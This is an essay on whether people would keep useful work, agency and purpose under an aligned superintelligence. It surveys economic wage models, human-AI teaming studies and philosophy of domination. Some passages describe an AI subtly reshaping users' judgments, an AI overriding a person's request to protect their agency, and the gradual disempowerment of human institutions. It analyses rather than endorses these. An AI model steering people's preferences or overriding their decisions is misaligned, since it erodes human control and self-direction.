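# Human roles, agency and meaningful work under an aligned superintelligence, and the case for human augmentation

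## What could be lost when a superintelligence does everything better

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task. None exists yet, and much of the writing about superintelligence concerns the danger that it would pursue aims its makers never intended. But suppose someone builds one that is aligned, meaning it acts in line with what people want, or would want on reflection. Diseases disappear, goods are plentiful, and machines do every job better than any person could. It is an open question whether people would then still have useful work, direct their own lives, or find much reason to do anything. Some writers look for an answer in augmentation, which means raising a person's own abilities by biological, electronic or computational means rather than giving them a better tool.

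The philosopher Nick Bostrom posed the best-known version of this question. His earlier book *Superintelligence* examined how AI development might go wrong. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that it goes right and asks what point human existence would then have. The people who build AI now treat AI that outperforms humans as a near prospect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that if exponential progress continues, AI will be better than humans "at essentially everything" within a few years. He called the continuation uncertain, and his company sells AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can do whatever a person can do through a computer. That is a lower bar than superintelligence,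 but the difference would matter little to workers displaced by such a model.

### Why alignment leaves the question open

Alignment concerns what a system aims at and doesn't determine who does the work. The better an aligned system performs, the less work it leaves for people. If people want to be healthy, a superintelligence that shares that aim will cure them, doing work that doctors would otherwise have done.

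People's wish to be useful is also harder to satisfy than most wishes. A superintelligence can meet a wish for food or shelter by producing more of either. But human help can make a difference only if the superintelligence leaves undone something it could have done, or makes people more capable. This is why the literature repeatedly proposes two remedies, restraint and augmentation.

How much an aligned system would do for people depends on whether it is aligned with what they want now or with what they would want on reflection. On a busy evening, most people want someone else to file the tax return and cook the dinner, but when they think over their lives as a whole, they might want to have done more for themselves. A system aligned with present wants would take over one task after another, each time at somebody's request. A system aligned with reflective wants might decline some of those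 requests, and would then have to explain why to the person who asked. Conitzer, in *Ant Aligned Humans*, takes the question further by imagining humans who try to align themselves with ants. The humans would have to do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, rather than what humans consider good care. Conitzer worries that a weaker party's concepts may be too limited to offer any guidance.

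Being of no use to a superintelligence could protect people from exploitation. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers extract something from them. It argues that a mature superintelligence has no instrumental use for humanity, and so no reason of that sort to make human lives worse. People might therefore stay comfortable, though there is disagreement about whether comfort is enough.

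### Work, usefulness, agency and purpose

Discussions of this future tend to conflate paid work, useful roles, agency and purpose, largely because a job often supplies all four. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson lists structure, social identity and purpose alongside income as things a job provides. Paid work is activity that someone pays for. A useful role is an activity in which a person's contribution makes an outcome better than it would have been without that person. Agency is the power of a person or a society to shape what happens through its own choices. Purpose is having reasons to act that the person considers worth the effort.

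Suppose a machine can diagnose and treat all of a small-town doctor's patients better than she can, and is always available. She is no longer useful as a doctor, but she may still earn a salary. If the law still requires a licensed human to sign each prescription, the clinic will pay her to sign, even though her signature makes no difference to patients. She keeps her agency, since she can retire, move away, or stand for the council that decides how the hospital spends its money. She may also keep her purpose, if she loves medicine and spends her evenings working through hard cases for the satisfaction of getting them right.

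These losses can also occur in other combinations. If the machine has no hands and directs her through each examination minute by minute, she helps her patients but decides nothing. If the clinic closes and she sits with a dying neighbour who wants only her company, she is useful but earns nothing. In the most awkward case, the clinic lets her believe that her diagnoses count while software quietly overrules them. She has a purpose by the definition above, because she thinks her reasons are good, but she has no useful role. Anyone who feels that the clinic has cheated her already suspects that purpose should depend on actually being useful.

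A person who is worse than a machine at a task can still add something by doing it. In *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, the philosopher John Danaher defines obsolescence as "the state of no longer being useful or used", measured against some goal or standard. His example is the human computers, people who did arithmetic for scientific and military research. They lost none of their skill when electronic computers arrived, but the machines raised the standard beyond what any person could reach. A doctor is obsolete in this sense as soon as a machine outperforms her, but she still adds something if she treats patients the machine doesn't reach.

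People could be worse than machines at everything and still have jobs if any one of several limits holds. *What Will Remain for People to Do* includes comparative advantage among these limits, which means being the producer who gives up the least of other goods to make a given good, even if others make it better. It also includes customers' taste for human-made things and the belief that some moral decisions require a human.

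Stevenson reports Gallup survey data from 132 countries in which people in rich nations were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor nations more often said their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Religion seems to explain the second pattern, since the psychologists Oishi and Diener found that the negative link between income and meaning disappeared once they accounted for religiosity. These countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show what would happen to a person who lost a job and gained a fortune. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a society made rich by AI would also gain a sense of purpose.

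Agency requires more than having choices, because a person's choices may change nothing. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) breaks it into capacities that people would still need after delegating most tasks to AI: setting ends, giving reasons, contesting decisions, refusing or revising them, and taking part. The list is a proposal that nobody has validated as a scale. It includes the demanding condition that a right to refuse does not count if using it brings delay, worse service or suspicion. For example, a patient who may turn down the machine but must then wait eight months for a human doctor has little real freedom to refuse.

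Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, welcomes the automation of work, which he considers bad for most people most of the time. But he sees the automation of life more generally as a threat, partly because it could turn people into passive recipients of benefits who no longer bring about changes themselves. These views would be inconsistent if "work" meant both jobs and agency, so the distinction between the two matters.

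### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of this loss. In shallow redundancy, no paid work requires a human. The writer Calum Chace, reviewing Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, explains that machines do everything people do for money, and do it cheaper, better and faster. A few jobs might survive where customers insist on a conscious worker, but Chace adds that Bostrom expects conscious machines, if they came, to take those too. People in this condition can still garden, raise children, study and keep fit, and their effort still achieves something. Bostrom does not regard this condition as a tragedy. A review on the Bayesian Investor website, also called *Deep Utopia* (2024), cites retired people and children who no longer have to work as his counterexamples to the idea that having no job is a failure.

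In deep redundancy, human effort is unnecessary even for private ends. Hammerton (2024) relays two of Bostrom's examples in his review of *Deep Utopia*. Tiny robots condition the body during sleep and AI-directed brain editing installs knowledge and skills, so neither exercise nor study has a practical point. Parenting is the hardest case to accept. The Independent quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence could build "a perfect parent substitute", so that parents who did the job themselves would slightly harm their child. The newspaper notes a few exceptions where value depends on who made something, such as a child's drawing for its parents.

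Bostrom uses the term "post-instrumental condition" for a world in which human effort serves no practical purpose. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), he compared practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. Chores like paying the rent and brushing one's teeth have given shape to every human life so far, and he thinks it is a real question what would do so in a life without them.

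Of the doctor's four possessions, shallow redundancy removes paid work, while deep redundancy removes usefulness, including a person's usefulness to herself. Neither kind of redundancy removes agency or purpose by definition, so anyone who believes these would also be lost has to argue for it.

Besides a superintelligence, deep redundancy requires the sleeping-body robots, the brain editor and whatever else a "technologically mature" civilisation might build. Chace finds the assumption of such maturity implausible, arguing that every problem solved in the past has revealed new ones. That argument generalises from a history in which humans did all the solving, so it carries limited weight here. Still, according to The Independent's summary, technological maturity could be anywhere from years to millennia away, and people could spend a long time in shallow redundancy before reaching it, if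 they reached it at all.

### The positions and the argument for augmentation

There are four main positions in this debate. Danaher holds that purpose survives without usefulness. Machines have long outplayed everyone at chess, yet people still train for years and enter tournaments because they value the playing. Bostrom leans the same way. Others hold that purpose, or at least meaning, needs usefulness. Hammerton cites the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, on whose theory a meaningful life has to produce value in the world, which a wholly redundant person cannot do. A third group hopes that augmentation would restore people's usefulness. Danaher calls one version of this the "Cyborg Utopia" and doubts that it would be as practical or as attractive as it first appears. A fourth group thinks the superintelligence should hold back, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Amputation of Destiny*,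 a criticism of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

In *Human Life in a Post AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen expects people to suffer from too much meaning rather than too little. He predicts "a kind of exhaustion" because the stakes of the coming decades will be so high. He limits this claim to his listeners' foreseeable lives, and it fits a turbulent transition better than a world in which a superintelligence has already settled everything important.

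The case for augmentation, stated in full, has five premises:

1. An aligned superintelligence would leave people in charge of their own lives.
2. People need to be of use, and comfort or pleasure does not make up for the lack of it.
3. A superintelligence could greatly raise human abilities.
4. People whose abilities it had raised would have useful things to do.
5. They would still be themselves.

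If all five hold, people who had lost their useful roles would have good reason to augment themselves, and an aligned superintelligence would have good reason to help them. The argument also assumes that people would lose those roles, but comparative advantage might prevent that.

Each premise can fail separately, with different results. If people do not need to be of use, augmentation may be enjoyable, but there is no loss for it to remedy. If the superintelligence does not leave people in charge, they may never be offered augmentation, or may be augmented without choosing it. If the superintelligence cannot raise their abilities by much, the remedy is unavailable. If augmented people still had nothing useful to do, they would be more intelligent but no less redundant. And if augmentation turned them into different people, the useful role would go to someone other than the person who had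 lacked one.

Some of the premises are also in tension. A system that understands minds well enough to redesign one for a job can probably do the job itself, so it is unclear how useful augmentation would be. People could be augmented further, until they approach the machine's own level, but the further the change goes, the harder it becomes to say that the person who asked for it is still there. The most extreme form is whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer so that it thinks as that brain did. An emulation might be fast and expandable enough to be useful, but philosophers have never agreed on whether it would be the same person.

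The argument is often paired with the claim that a period of safety would come first, in which people could decide without haste whether and how to change themselves. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the starting point existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. He proposes that a long reflection should follow, in which humanity considers what future it wants before committing to one. The five premises could all be true without such a period. It would give people time, for instance to see whether the first volunteers for augmentation still recognise themselves, and whether their families still recognise them, before anyone else follows. But if people need to be of use, as the argument assumes, everyone who lives through the period without augmentation goes without something they need. If the period lasts for several generations, most of them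 will never have had it.

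## Whether human labour stays useful beside better machines

The case for augmentation assumes that unaugmented people would run out of useful work. David Ricardo's two-hundred-year-old theory of trade gives some reason to doubt this. He showed that a country can gain by trading with another that is better at making everything, as long as each concentrates on the goods in which it has a comparative advantage. A reader commenting on *Amputation of Destiny* offered this as a reason why superintelligent machines would go on dealing with people.

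### Trade with a better producer

Another commenter gave a numerical example. Suppose a machine can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a person can make one widget or one gadget. The machine is better at both, but it gives up two gadgets for each widget it makes, while the person gives up only one. If they trade at 1.5 gadgets per widget, the person can spend the year making a widget and trade it for 1.5 gadgets, 50% more than they could have made themselves. The machine's owner gets a widget for 1.5 gadgets instead of giving up two to make it. Both sides gain, and they would still gain if the machine were a million times faster at both tasks.

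The trade works because the machine's time is limited, so whatever it does has an opportunity cost. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the common comparison of humans to ants in relation to an advanced AI. Even if the comparison holds, humans might have something to offer, because the AI could always be doing something else.

The example counts years of work but not the resources needed to support the person, so the same commenter redid it per unit of resources. Suppose one unit can support either a machine or a person. Two machines can together produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. A machine and a person can produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, so replacing the person with a second machine roughly doubles output.

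In a market, this would affect the person through the price of food, land and energy. Nobody would pay more than two gadgets for the person's widget, since the machine can make one by giving up two gadgets. Suppose that the resources that feed and house the person for a year could instead run a hundredth of a machine, which would make 20 gadgets. Machine owners would bid up to 20 gadgets for those resources, and someone living on a wage of two could not afford to eat. Ricardo's principle still holds, because the person does better by trading than by not trading, but it does not imply that the gain will cover the cost of living.

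A person who owned some land could rent it to the machine owners and live well, though as a landlord rather than a worker. An aligned superintelligence would presumably feed everyone whether or not they worked, so any widget a person made would be a gain over that person being idle. Comparative advantage therefore protects people's usefulness better than it protects their wages, but that usefulness is small when machines make widgets by the thousand. Even that gain disappears if the person's work uses tools, materials or supervision that would produce more elsewhere.

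### Wages when machines can do everything

Economists have modelled what happens to wages when AI can do every task a person can. This is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that a finite amount of computing power is enough to do any kind of work, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. For physical work, computing power includes the energy that the machines need. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or advancing science, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps the judging of court cases. In the long run, machines take on all the bottleneck work, and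 people keep some of the supplementary work.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee that people would keep some of the bottleneck tasks to themselves. If they kept half, output from the machines' half would grow every year with compute, while output from the people's half would stay the same and hold back the whole economy. Moving some compute into the people's half would then raise total output. Restrepo adds that Ricardo's theory requires only one of two countries to specialise. A very large country makes both goods and sets their relative price.

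Once machines do some of every bottleneck task, a person's work is worth the compute it saves. The wage is A × CEU, where A is the output from one more unit of compute and CEU is the compute needed to replicate the person's most computationally demanding work. Workers left with supplementary tasks earn less, because at a higher wage it would be cheaper to automate those tasks. Wages therefore have a ceiling, while compute owners' income does not, and the labour share (the fraction of national income that goes to workers) falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and up to 10^54 for all the computers the economy might one day have. At the higher figure, ten billion brains would together perform 10^28 operations per second, or one part in 10^26 of the total.

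The ceiling on wages could also be very low, because it depends on how much compute a machine needs for the task, not how much the brain uses. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that a basic computer does a simple calculation in one operation, while the brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Anyone paid for the compute they saved would therefore earn almost nothing by doing arithmetic. Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each task eventually stops falling. If a superintelligence kept finding methods that needed less compute, the ceiling would keep falling too.

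Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If a few workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced exactly as people did before, they would earn the old wage. A competitive market already puts workers where they produce most, so they must have been earning at least that much outside the zone. The proof works only if labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If workers in the zone also need land and energy, they have to outbid the AGI economy for them, which is the difficulty the widget-maker had with food. Restrepo acknowledges this and replies that AGI would also expand the supply of such resources.

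Korinek and Suh's results are gloomier. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them and assume that machines can do everything below a rising threshold. Every task is necessary, so a shortage of any one holds back output. Automation at first raises wages, because plentiful machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Later it crowds displaced workers into fewer and fewer tasks, and wages fall, sometimes abruptly. In an example with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, and then fall by about 85 percent. By the time machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, there are more than enough people to do the rest, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

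Korinek and Suh simulated four futures, which differ in how fast machines take over tasks and whether any tasks are left at the end.

| Scenario | Tasks that machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year and never reaches zero | Rise indefinitely, while output grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All of them within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
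| Aggressive AGI | All of them within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many very quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, output grows by 18 percent a year after the collapse, and nearly all the growth goes to owners of capital.

"Collapse" here means a fall from a peak. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage under full automation equals the wage in an economy with no automation. Restrepo's proof also starts from an economy without automation, which explains much of the apparent disagreement. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, object that today's economy is already partly automated. They consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" because it is unclear whether moving from partial to full automation would raise wages. They add that wages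 have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

Scarce natural resources make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh gave minerals a 10 percent weight in production, wages peaked after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stopped being scarce after 25. Automated research has the opposite effect, since better technology makes every worker more productive and can raise wages again after a collapse. Their paper models the two separately, so it does not show which effect would be larger.

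Newer models suggest that average pay will be a poor guide to how most people fare. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), wages approach zero near full automation if the number of people seeking work stays constant, even though average income in the jobs people still hold can keep rising. A few people might be very well paid while most find no job. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages rise while AI complements human labour and fall if AI can perfectly replace it. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages while reducing the labour share, which in the US had already fallen from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. But that estimate is for an economy in which people still do much of the work, and a superintelligence would be much closer to a perfect replacement.

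Economists who expect human work to last mostly argue from cost. Restrepo thinks machines might never take over much of today's work, because compute would have more valuable uses. Fortune (2026) described this as the view that most of what people do isn't important enough to replace. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already perform, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also note that microprocessors improved by 52 percent a year from 1994 to 2003 but only 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2018. These are good reasons to expect full automation to come slowly, but they are weaker once a superintelligence exists, since it could work on chips and algorithms itself.

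Cheap human labour may be safe from automation and still matter very little. Restrepo writes that people today work feeling that they would be missed if they stopped. If half of them stopped now, the economy would collapse, but after AGI it would barely change, even though everyone who stopped had been earning a wage.

Official figures for 2026 from Singapore, collected in *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), show employers changing jobs more often than cutting them. In the data, 28.5 percent of firms reported adopting AI, and 70.7 percent of the adopters reported higher productivity. Firms mentioned redesigned roles (18.9 percent) about three times as often as reduced headcount (6.2 percent). Entry-level openings for professionals, managers, executives and technicians rose slightly, from 32,500 in December 2025 to 32,800 in March 2026. However, the firms judged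 their own productivity, and the figures leave out much of the time people spent checking and fixing AI output. National totals can also hide steep losses in a few occupations, and results from one small country may not hold elsewhere.

### Whether people improve a better machine's work

The wage models assume that human labour always adds something to output. But a person who checks or overrules a better machine can make the result worse.

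Human players could once improve on a chess program's play, but the advantage did not last. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a chess program during the game. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of humans and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. For some years afterwards, people cited such teams as evidence that a human and a machine together would beat either alone. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website, states that a human and an AI together now play better than a human but worse than the AI alone, though it gives no match results. The essay also considers whether humans would remain useful for their different perspective, and argues that a superintelligence could get more varied advice by designing a range of AI minds.

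*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments outside chess, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, the teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. When people were better than the AI, the teams beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the teams fell 0.54 short of the AI alone.

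One set of experiments in the collection shows the difference well because it used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, whereas people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

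The AI systems in these experiments are several generations old, but newer ones don't obviously help the case for human work, because more tasks become like the hotel reviews as AI improves. In more than 95 percent of the experiments, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Those teams did slightly better than either partner alone, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Teams also tended to gain when the task was to create something rather than choose between options. That result is uncertain too, but it makes sense if the person knows what picture or text they want and the AI fills in the details.

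Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think these experiments underrate people. They re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that the typical participant had a single session, about 30 trials and no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Compared with the better of the two partners working alone, teams did 0.12 standard deviations better with that feedback and 0.17 worse without it, though neither figure clearly differs from zero. When the AI also explained its advice, teams did 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it. None of the experiments compared feedback with no feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

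Learning can remove the loss without making people useful. In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow participants over time, people given informative signals learned to align with an AI that was better than they were. Someone who learns to do this perfectly does only as well as the AI would alone. To add anything, a person has to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets ten wrong. A reviewer who spots all ten but also wrongly overrules just over 1 percent of the correct decisions makes the overall results worse. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes, and people would find them harder to recognise.

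Practice would improve a reviewer's judgement, but automation tends to remove the chance to practise. Wu and colleagues observe that the tasks easiest to hand to AI are the high-volume, routine ones on which junior staff learn to recognise a bad result. If the AI does those tasks, the next generation of supervisors will approve work they cannot assess. Wu and colleagues want organisations to keep giving people enough substantive work to preserve the skill. Employers would have to pay for that practice even though the AI would do the work better.

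### Roles that call for a human

In some roles, people want a human partly for their own sake. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes. Spectators pay to watch human struggle and achievement, which a faster machine can't offer. Korinek and Suh use "nostalgic jobs" for work that a society might reserve for humans even after machines could do it as well or better, and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples.

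These roles are not equally secure. If AI judges proved much less biased and erratic than human ones, it would be hard to justify sending defendants before a human, since they want a fair verdict. A priest's position depends more on the congregation believing that the priest is human. Korinek and Suh imagine a robot with more emotional insight than any human priest, which performs slightly imperfectly so that nobody notices it is a robot. Therapists may be even less secure. Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. He thinks enough compute could make up for the missing "human touch", though perhaps at too high a price. His argument doesn't apply to athletes, because no amount of compute can turn a machine's sprint into a human one.

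How many people such roles could occupy depends mainly on how many others each person serves. If everyone wants an hour a week alone with a priest or counsellor, and each priest or counsellor works 30 hours a week, about one person in thirty can have the job. If people attend in congregations of 200 instead, one in 6,000 is enough. A football match needs 22 players whether a thousand people watch or a hundred million. The need for judges depends on how often people sue each other or break the law. Individual care and company could provide work for everyone. If everyone wanted ten hours a week of another person's undivided attention, each person would on average have to provide ten hours. But people would have to keep preferring human company for all those hours, even with Restrepo's tireless therapist available.

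In Korinek and Suh's model, a small sector reserved for humans can support everyone. Workers displaced from other tasks move into the reserved ones, and their labour becomes scarce again as capital accumulates. With the values from their simulations and 5 percent of tasks reserved permanently, their equations imply a wage about a hundred times the wage under full automation. This result depends on people needing the reserved services so much that a shortage of them holds back the rest of the economy. That might be true of judging if a society refused to enforce any contract without a human judge, but it seems implausible for football. Restrepo classes both judicial work and entertainment as supplementary, and in his model wages for such work stay below the cost of automating it.

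The model also assumes that anyone can do any reserved job, but few people can race well enough that others would pay to watch. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group at the top earned more and more, while the rest earned only what a machine would. Reserving work for people also reduces output. When they slowed automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, the economy lost little output at first but eventually gave up almost all it could have had.

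Far more people raise children than work in churches, courts or sport, and parents have never been paid for it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists parenting with care, friendship and moral judgment among activities that can stay valuable even when machines imitate some of what they produce. Whether parenting would remain useful depends on which outcomes count. If only the child's health and abilities matter, Bostrom's perfect parent substitute would do better than the parents. But it may also matter to the child to have grown up with its own parents, which no substitute can provide. Parenting fills only part of a life, however. Raising two children born three years apart takes about 21 years, which is roughly a quarter of an eighty-year life but only about a twentieth of the roughly four-hundred-year lives of citizens in Banks's Culture.

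## Whether people keep agency when a superintelligence acts for them

People with no useful role could still decide where to live, whom to marry and how to spend the day. The first premise of the case for augmentation is that an aligned superintelligence would leave such decisions to them, along with the larger ones people make together. This premise could be false even if people want to run their own lives and an aligned system does what people want. People also want many other things, and a system that keeps providing those could leave them with less and less to decide.

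### How help could reduce agency

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that people would lose agency even if an AI understood human values perfectly and sought no power for itself. They start from the usual definition of alignment, on which a system is aligned if it does nothing that people would judge to be bad. Under that definition, human judgement is a fixed standard that the system cannot affect. But people's intentions have biological and social causes, and a system that advises someone every day is one of those causes. The system can therefore come to meet the standard partly by changing what that person judges to be bad.

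People might not notice that they are losing agency, because the feeling of being in control is separate from actually having an effect. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that evolution gave people the feeling because the two used to go together. A superintelligence also has to balance agency against the other things people value. Over time it replaces objectives that are hard to satisfy with easier ones, and the range of options shrinks. For example, someone who asks it for a restaurant every Friday gets good suggestions, stops looking at the alternatives, and finds after some years that they have closed. If the same process were repeated across politics and the economy, people would eventually no longer be in charge of either.

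Mitelut and colleagues illustrated the process by simulating a person who repeatedly chose among four actions. The actions paid off with different probabilities but were equally good in the long run, and the value of each drifted at random. At each step, an AI worked out the best action and nudged its value, in one version by only a two-hundredth as much as the random drift. Over 10,000 steps, the person came to choose one action almost exclusively. The result was similar when the AI kept using its initial knowledge of the person's values.

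Such a small push can matter because it is always in the same direction. If the random steps are independent, they mostly cancel, and 10,000 of them typically move a value only about 100 steps from where it began. A push of a two-hundredth of a step, repeated 10,000 times, moves it 50 steps.

However, the simulation assumes the most disputed point, that an AI's suggestion makes the suggested action more valuable. An adviser who only reported which action was best would not make it more valuable. The simulated person also earned much more reward than without the AI, and could presumably still have chosen any of the other three actions. Similarly, a diner who goes to the same restaurant every Friday because it has become the best in town can still go elsewhere, as long as other restaurants stay open. The simulation therefore shows how people's behaviour could narrow, but it is weaker evidence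 that their options would narrow.

A commenter on the summary objected that wanting several good options is a typical human value, so an AI that learned human values would learn to preserve those options. The author replied that a system has to give agency priority, because otherwise its optimising will erode truth and other human values, which are flexible and not protected by firm biological limits. The objection works well for a system aligned with what people would want on reflection, if they would want to keep their options. It works less well for a system aligned with present wants, because its only standard is the wants it is helping to change.

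The proposed remedy is for the system to calculate agency separately from everything else it optimises. It would track the goals a person could still pursue and penalise the loss of any of them, if necessary so heavily that no benefit could outweigh it. The original paper presented the loss of agency as guaranteed without this separation, but a later version, *Position* (2024), says only that agency "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for". The weaker claim fits the evidence better. Mitelut and colleagues also want AI systems rather than people to judge whether an action preserves agency. If someone asked such a system to take over a task permanently, it might have to refuse, overriding the person's choice to protect their agency.

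### Decisions that remain a person's own

Mitelut and colleagues also hold that an agent loses power when another agent can predict what it will do, and they expect prediction to improve as neuroscientists record more of the brain. Researchers have already recorded a million neurons at once in mice. A poker player loses money when opponents can predict his play, but a man loses nothing when his wife knows he will order the fish, because she isn't competing with him.

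*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a LessWrong essay, makes a more general version of this point. People make decisions even though the laws of physics govern and carry out everything they do. The essay argues that a superintelligence could likewise foresee a person's actions, or perform them on the person's behalf, while the person still influences what those actions are. This argument relies on compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even if earlier causes determine everything. Readers who reject compatibilism will not find the comparison reassuring, though their objection applies to the laws of physics as well as to a superintelligence.

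A superintelligence, unlike physics, could also deliberately turn a person into someone who makes different decisions. To distinguish a person's own decisions from ones the superintelligence has produced, the essay considers all of that person's hypothetical histories, meaning every way their life might go under every possible influence. The full collection of histories depends only on the person, although the outside world determines which one actually happens. The essay then excludes any history in which something rewrites the person's brain. What the person decides in the remaining histories, taken together, determines their legitimate decisions.

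Suppose the small-town doctor's clinic has closed and she has to decide whether to stay or move to be near her daughter. A superintelligence that talks to her every day could probably get either answer from her by choosing which memories to bring up, so what she tells it is poor evidence of what she would decide for herself. Instead of asking her, it works through 1,000 ways the next year might go. In 200 of them somebody manipulates her or alters her brain, so it discards those. In the other 800 she talks to friends, spends a month at her daughter's, and perhaps learns to think a little more clearly. If she moves in 720 of the 800, moving is her own decision. If she moves in 410 and stays in 390, the outcome depends mostly on what happens to her that year, and this method does not settle the question.

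Counting is only one way to combine the histories. The essay mostly lets the person inside them decide how to combine them and which ones are legitimate, which makes the definition circular. In histories where the doctor takes a drug that sharpens her thinking, she might accept other histories with the drug, but in histories without it she might rule them out. The essay expresses hope for a stable answer but gives no argument that there is exactly one.

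If the construction works, people remain necessary however capable the machine becomes. A superintelligence cannot reach the doctor's decision for her, because a process that does not consult her would not be following her decision. But she may make that decision only within the superintelligence's calculations. A removal van could arrive at her door before she had thought about moving, and the move would still match what she would have decided. The essay accepts this and adds that people might decide, within the histories, that they want a life outside them. Similarly, the doctor might decide in most of her histories that she wants to make the choice herself, and the superintelligence would then have to wait for her to do so.

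A commenter on the essay raised the more practical objection that people who always defer to an AI may never develop the skills needed to make decisions, possibly including the ability to resist short-term urges. The author replied that the essay was about whether people's decisions become unnecessary, and that the histories give people a way to grow more capable. But that growth happens within the histories, and the objection concerns people outside them. The problem the commenter raised resembles the loss of practice that Wu and colleagues describe among junior staff.

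The problem is worse for children. The doctor has made decisions for decades, so the superintelligence can consider the histories of a definite person. A child who has consulted an AI about every choice since learning to speak has no such record of independent decisions. Histories that begin with that child lead to very different adults depending on the upbringing, so somebody has to choose the upbringing first. An aligned superintelligence could hold back to let children practice making decisions, but they would then have to live with some bad decisions that it could have prevented.

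### A kind master is still a master

People who make all their own decisions, and make them well, may still need someone's permission to do so. The philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as the absence of domination, which means a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in their life at will, even if they never do. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him come and go, keep his earnings and marry whom he likes. The master can withdraw these permissions whenever he wants, so the slave has reason to keep him happy.

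By this standard, people living under a superintelligence that could overrule them at will are not free. Better alignment makes interference less likely but does not remove the power to interfere. Mitelut and colleagues define agency as including both freedom from domination and the means to pursue one's goals. A system that calculates and protects agency as they propose could still choose to stop, so it would not fully satisfy their definition.

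The comparison with physics is less convincing here. A mountain that could bury a village does not dominate the villagers, because it has no will and they have no reason to please it. A superintelligence would be more like the mountain if its makers had fixed its aims so firmly that it could never act against people's considered wishes. Nobody would gain anything by flattering it, and much of what is bad about having a master would be missing. But people could hardly check the aims of something so much more intelligent, so they would have to take this on trust. Good reasons for that trust would not be enough to show that they were free from domination, since a slave may also have excellent reasons to trust his master.

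On Pettit's account, a state that can arrest any of its citizens does not dominate them as long as they control how it uses that power. The equivalent for a superintelligence would be that people can contest its decisions, correct it and switch it off. People would have to exercise this control together, because if any individual could switch the system off alone, someone soon would.

### Losing control of society as a whole

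*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose collective control without any machine seizing it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. A workforce can strike, and a government that angers its soldiers may not last. As AI takes over these contributions, institutions need people less, and competition pushes firms and states to give AI more of the decisions. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend in the others, for example when firms that employ hardly anyone use their profits to influence the law. A strike would be no threat in an economy like the one Restrepo models, which would barely change if half the workers stopped working.

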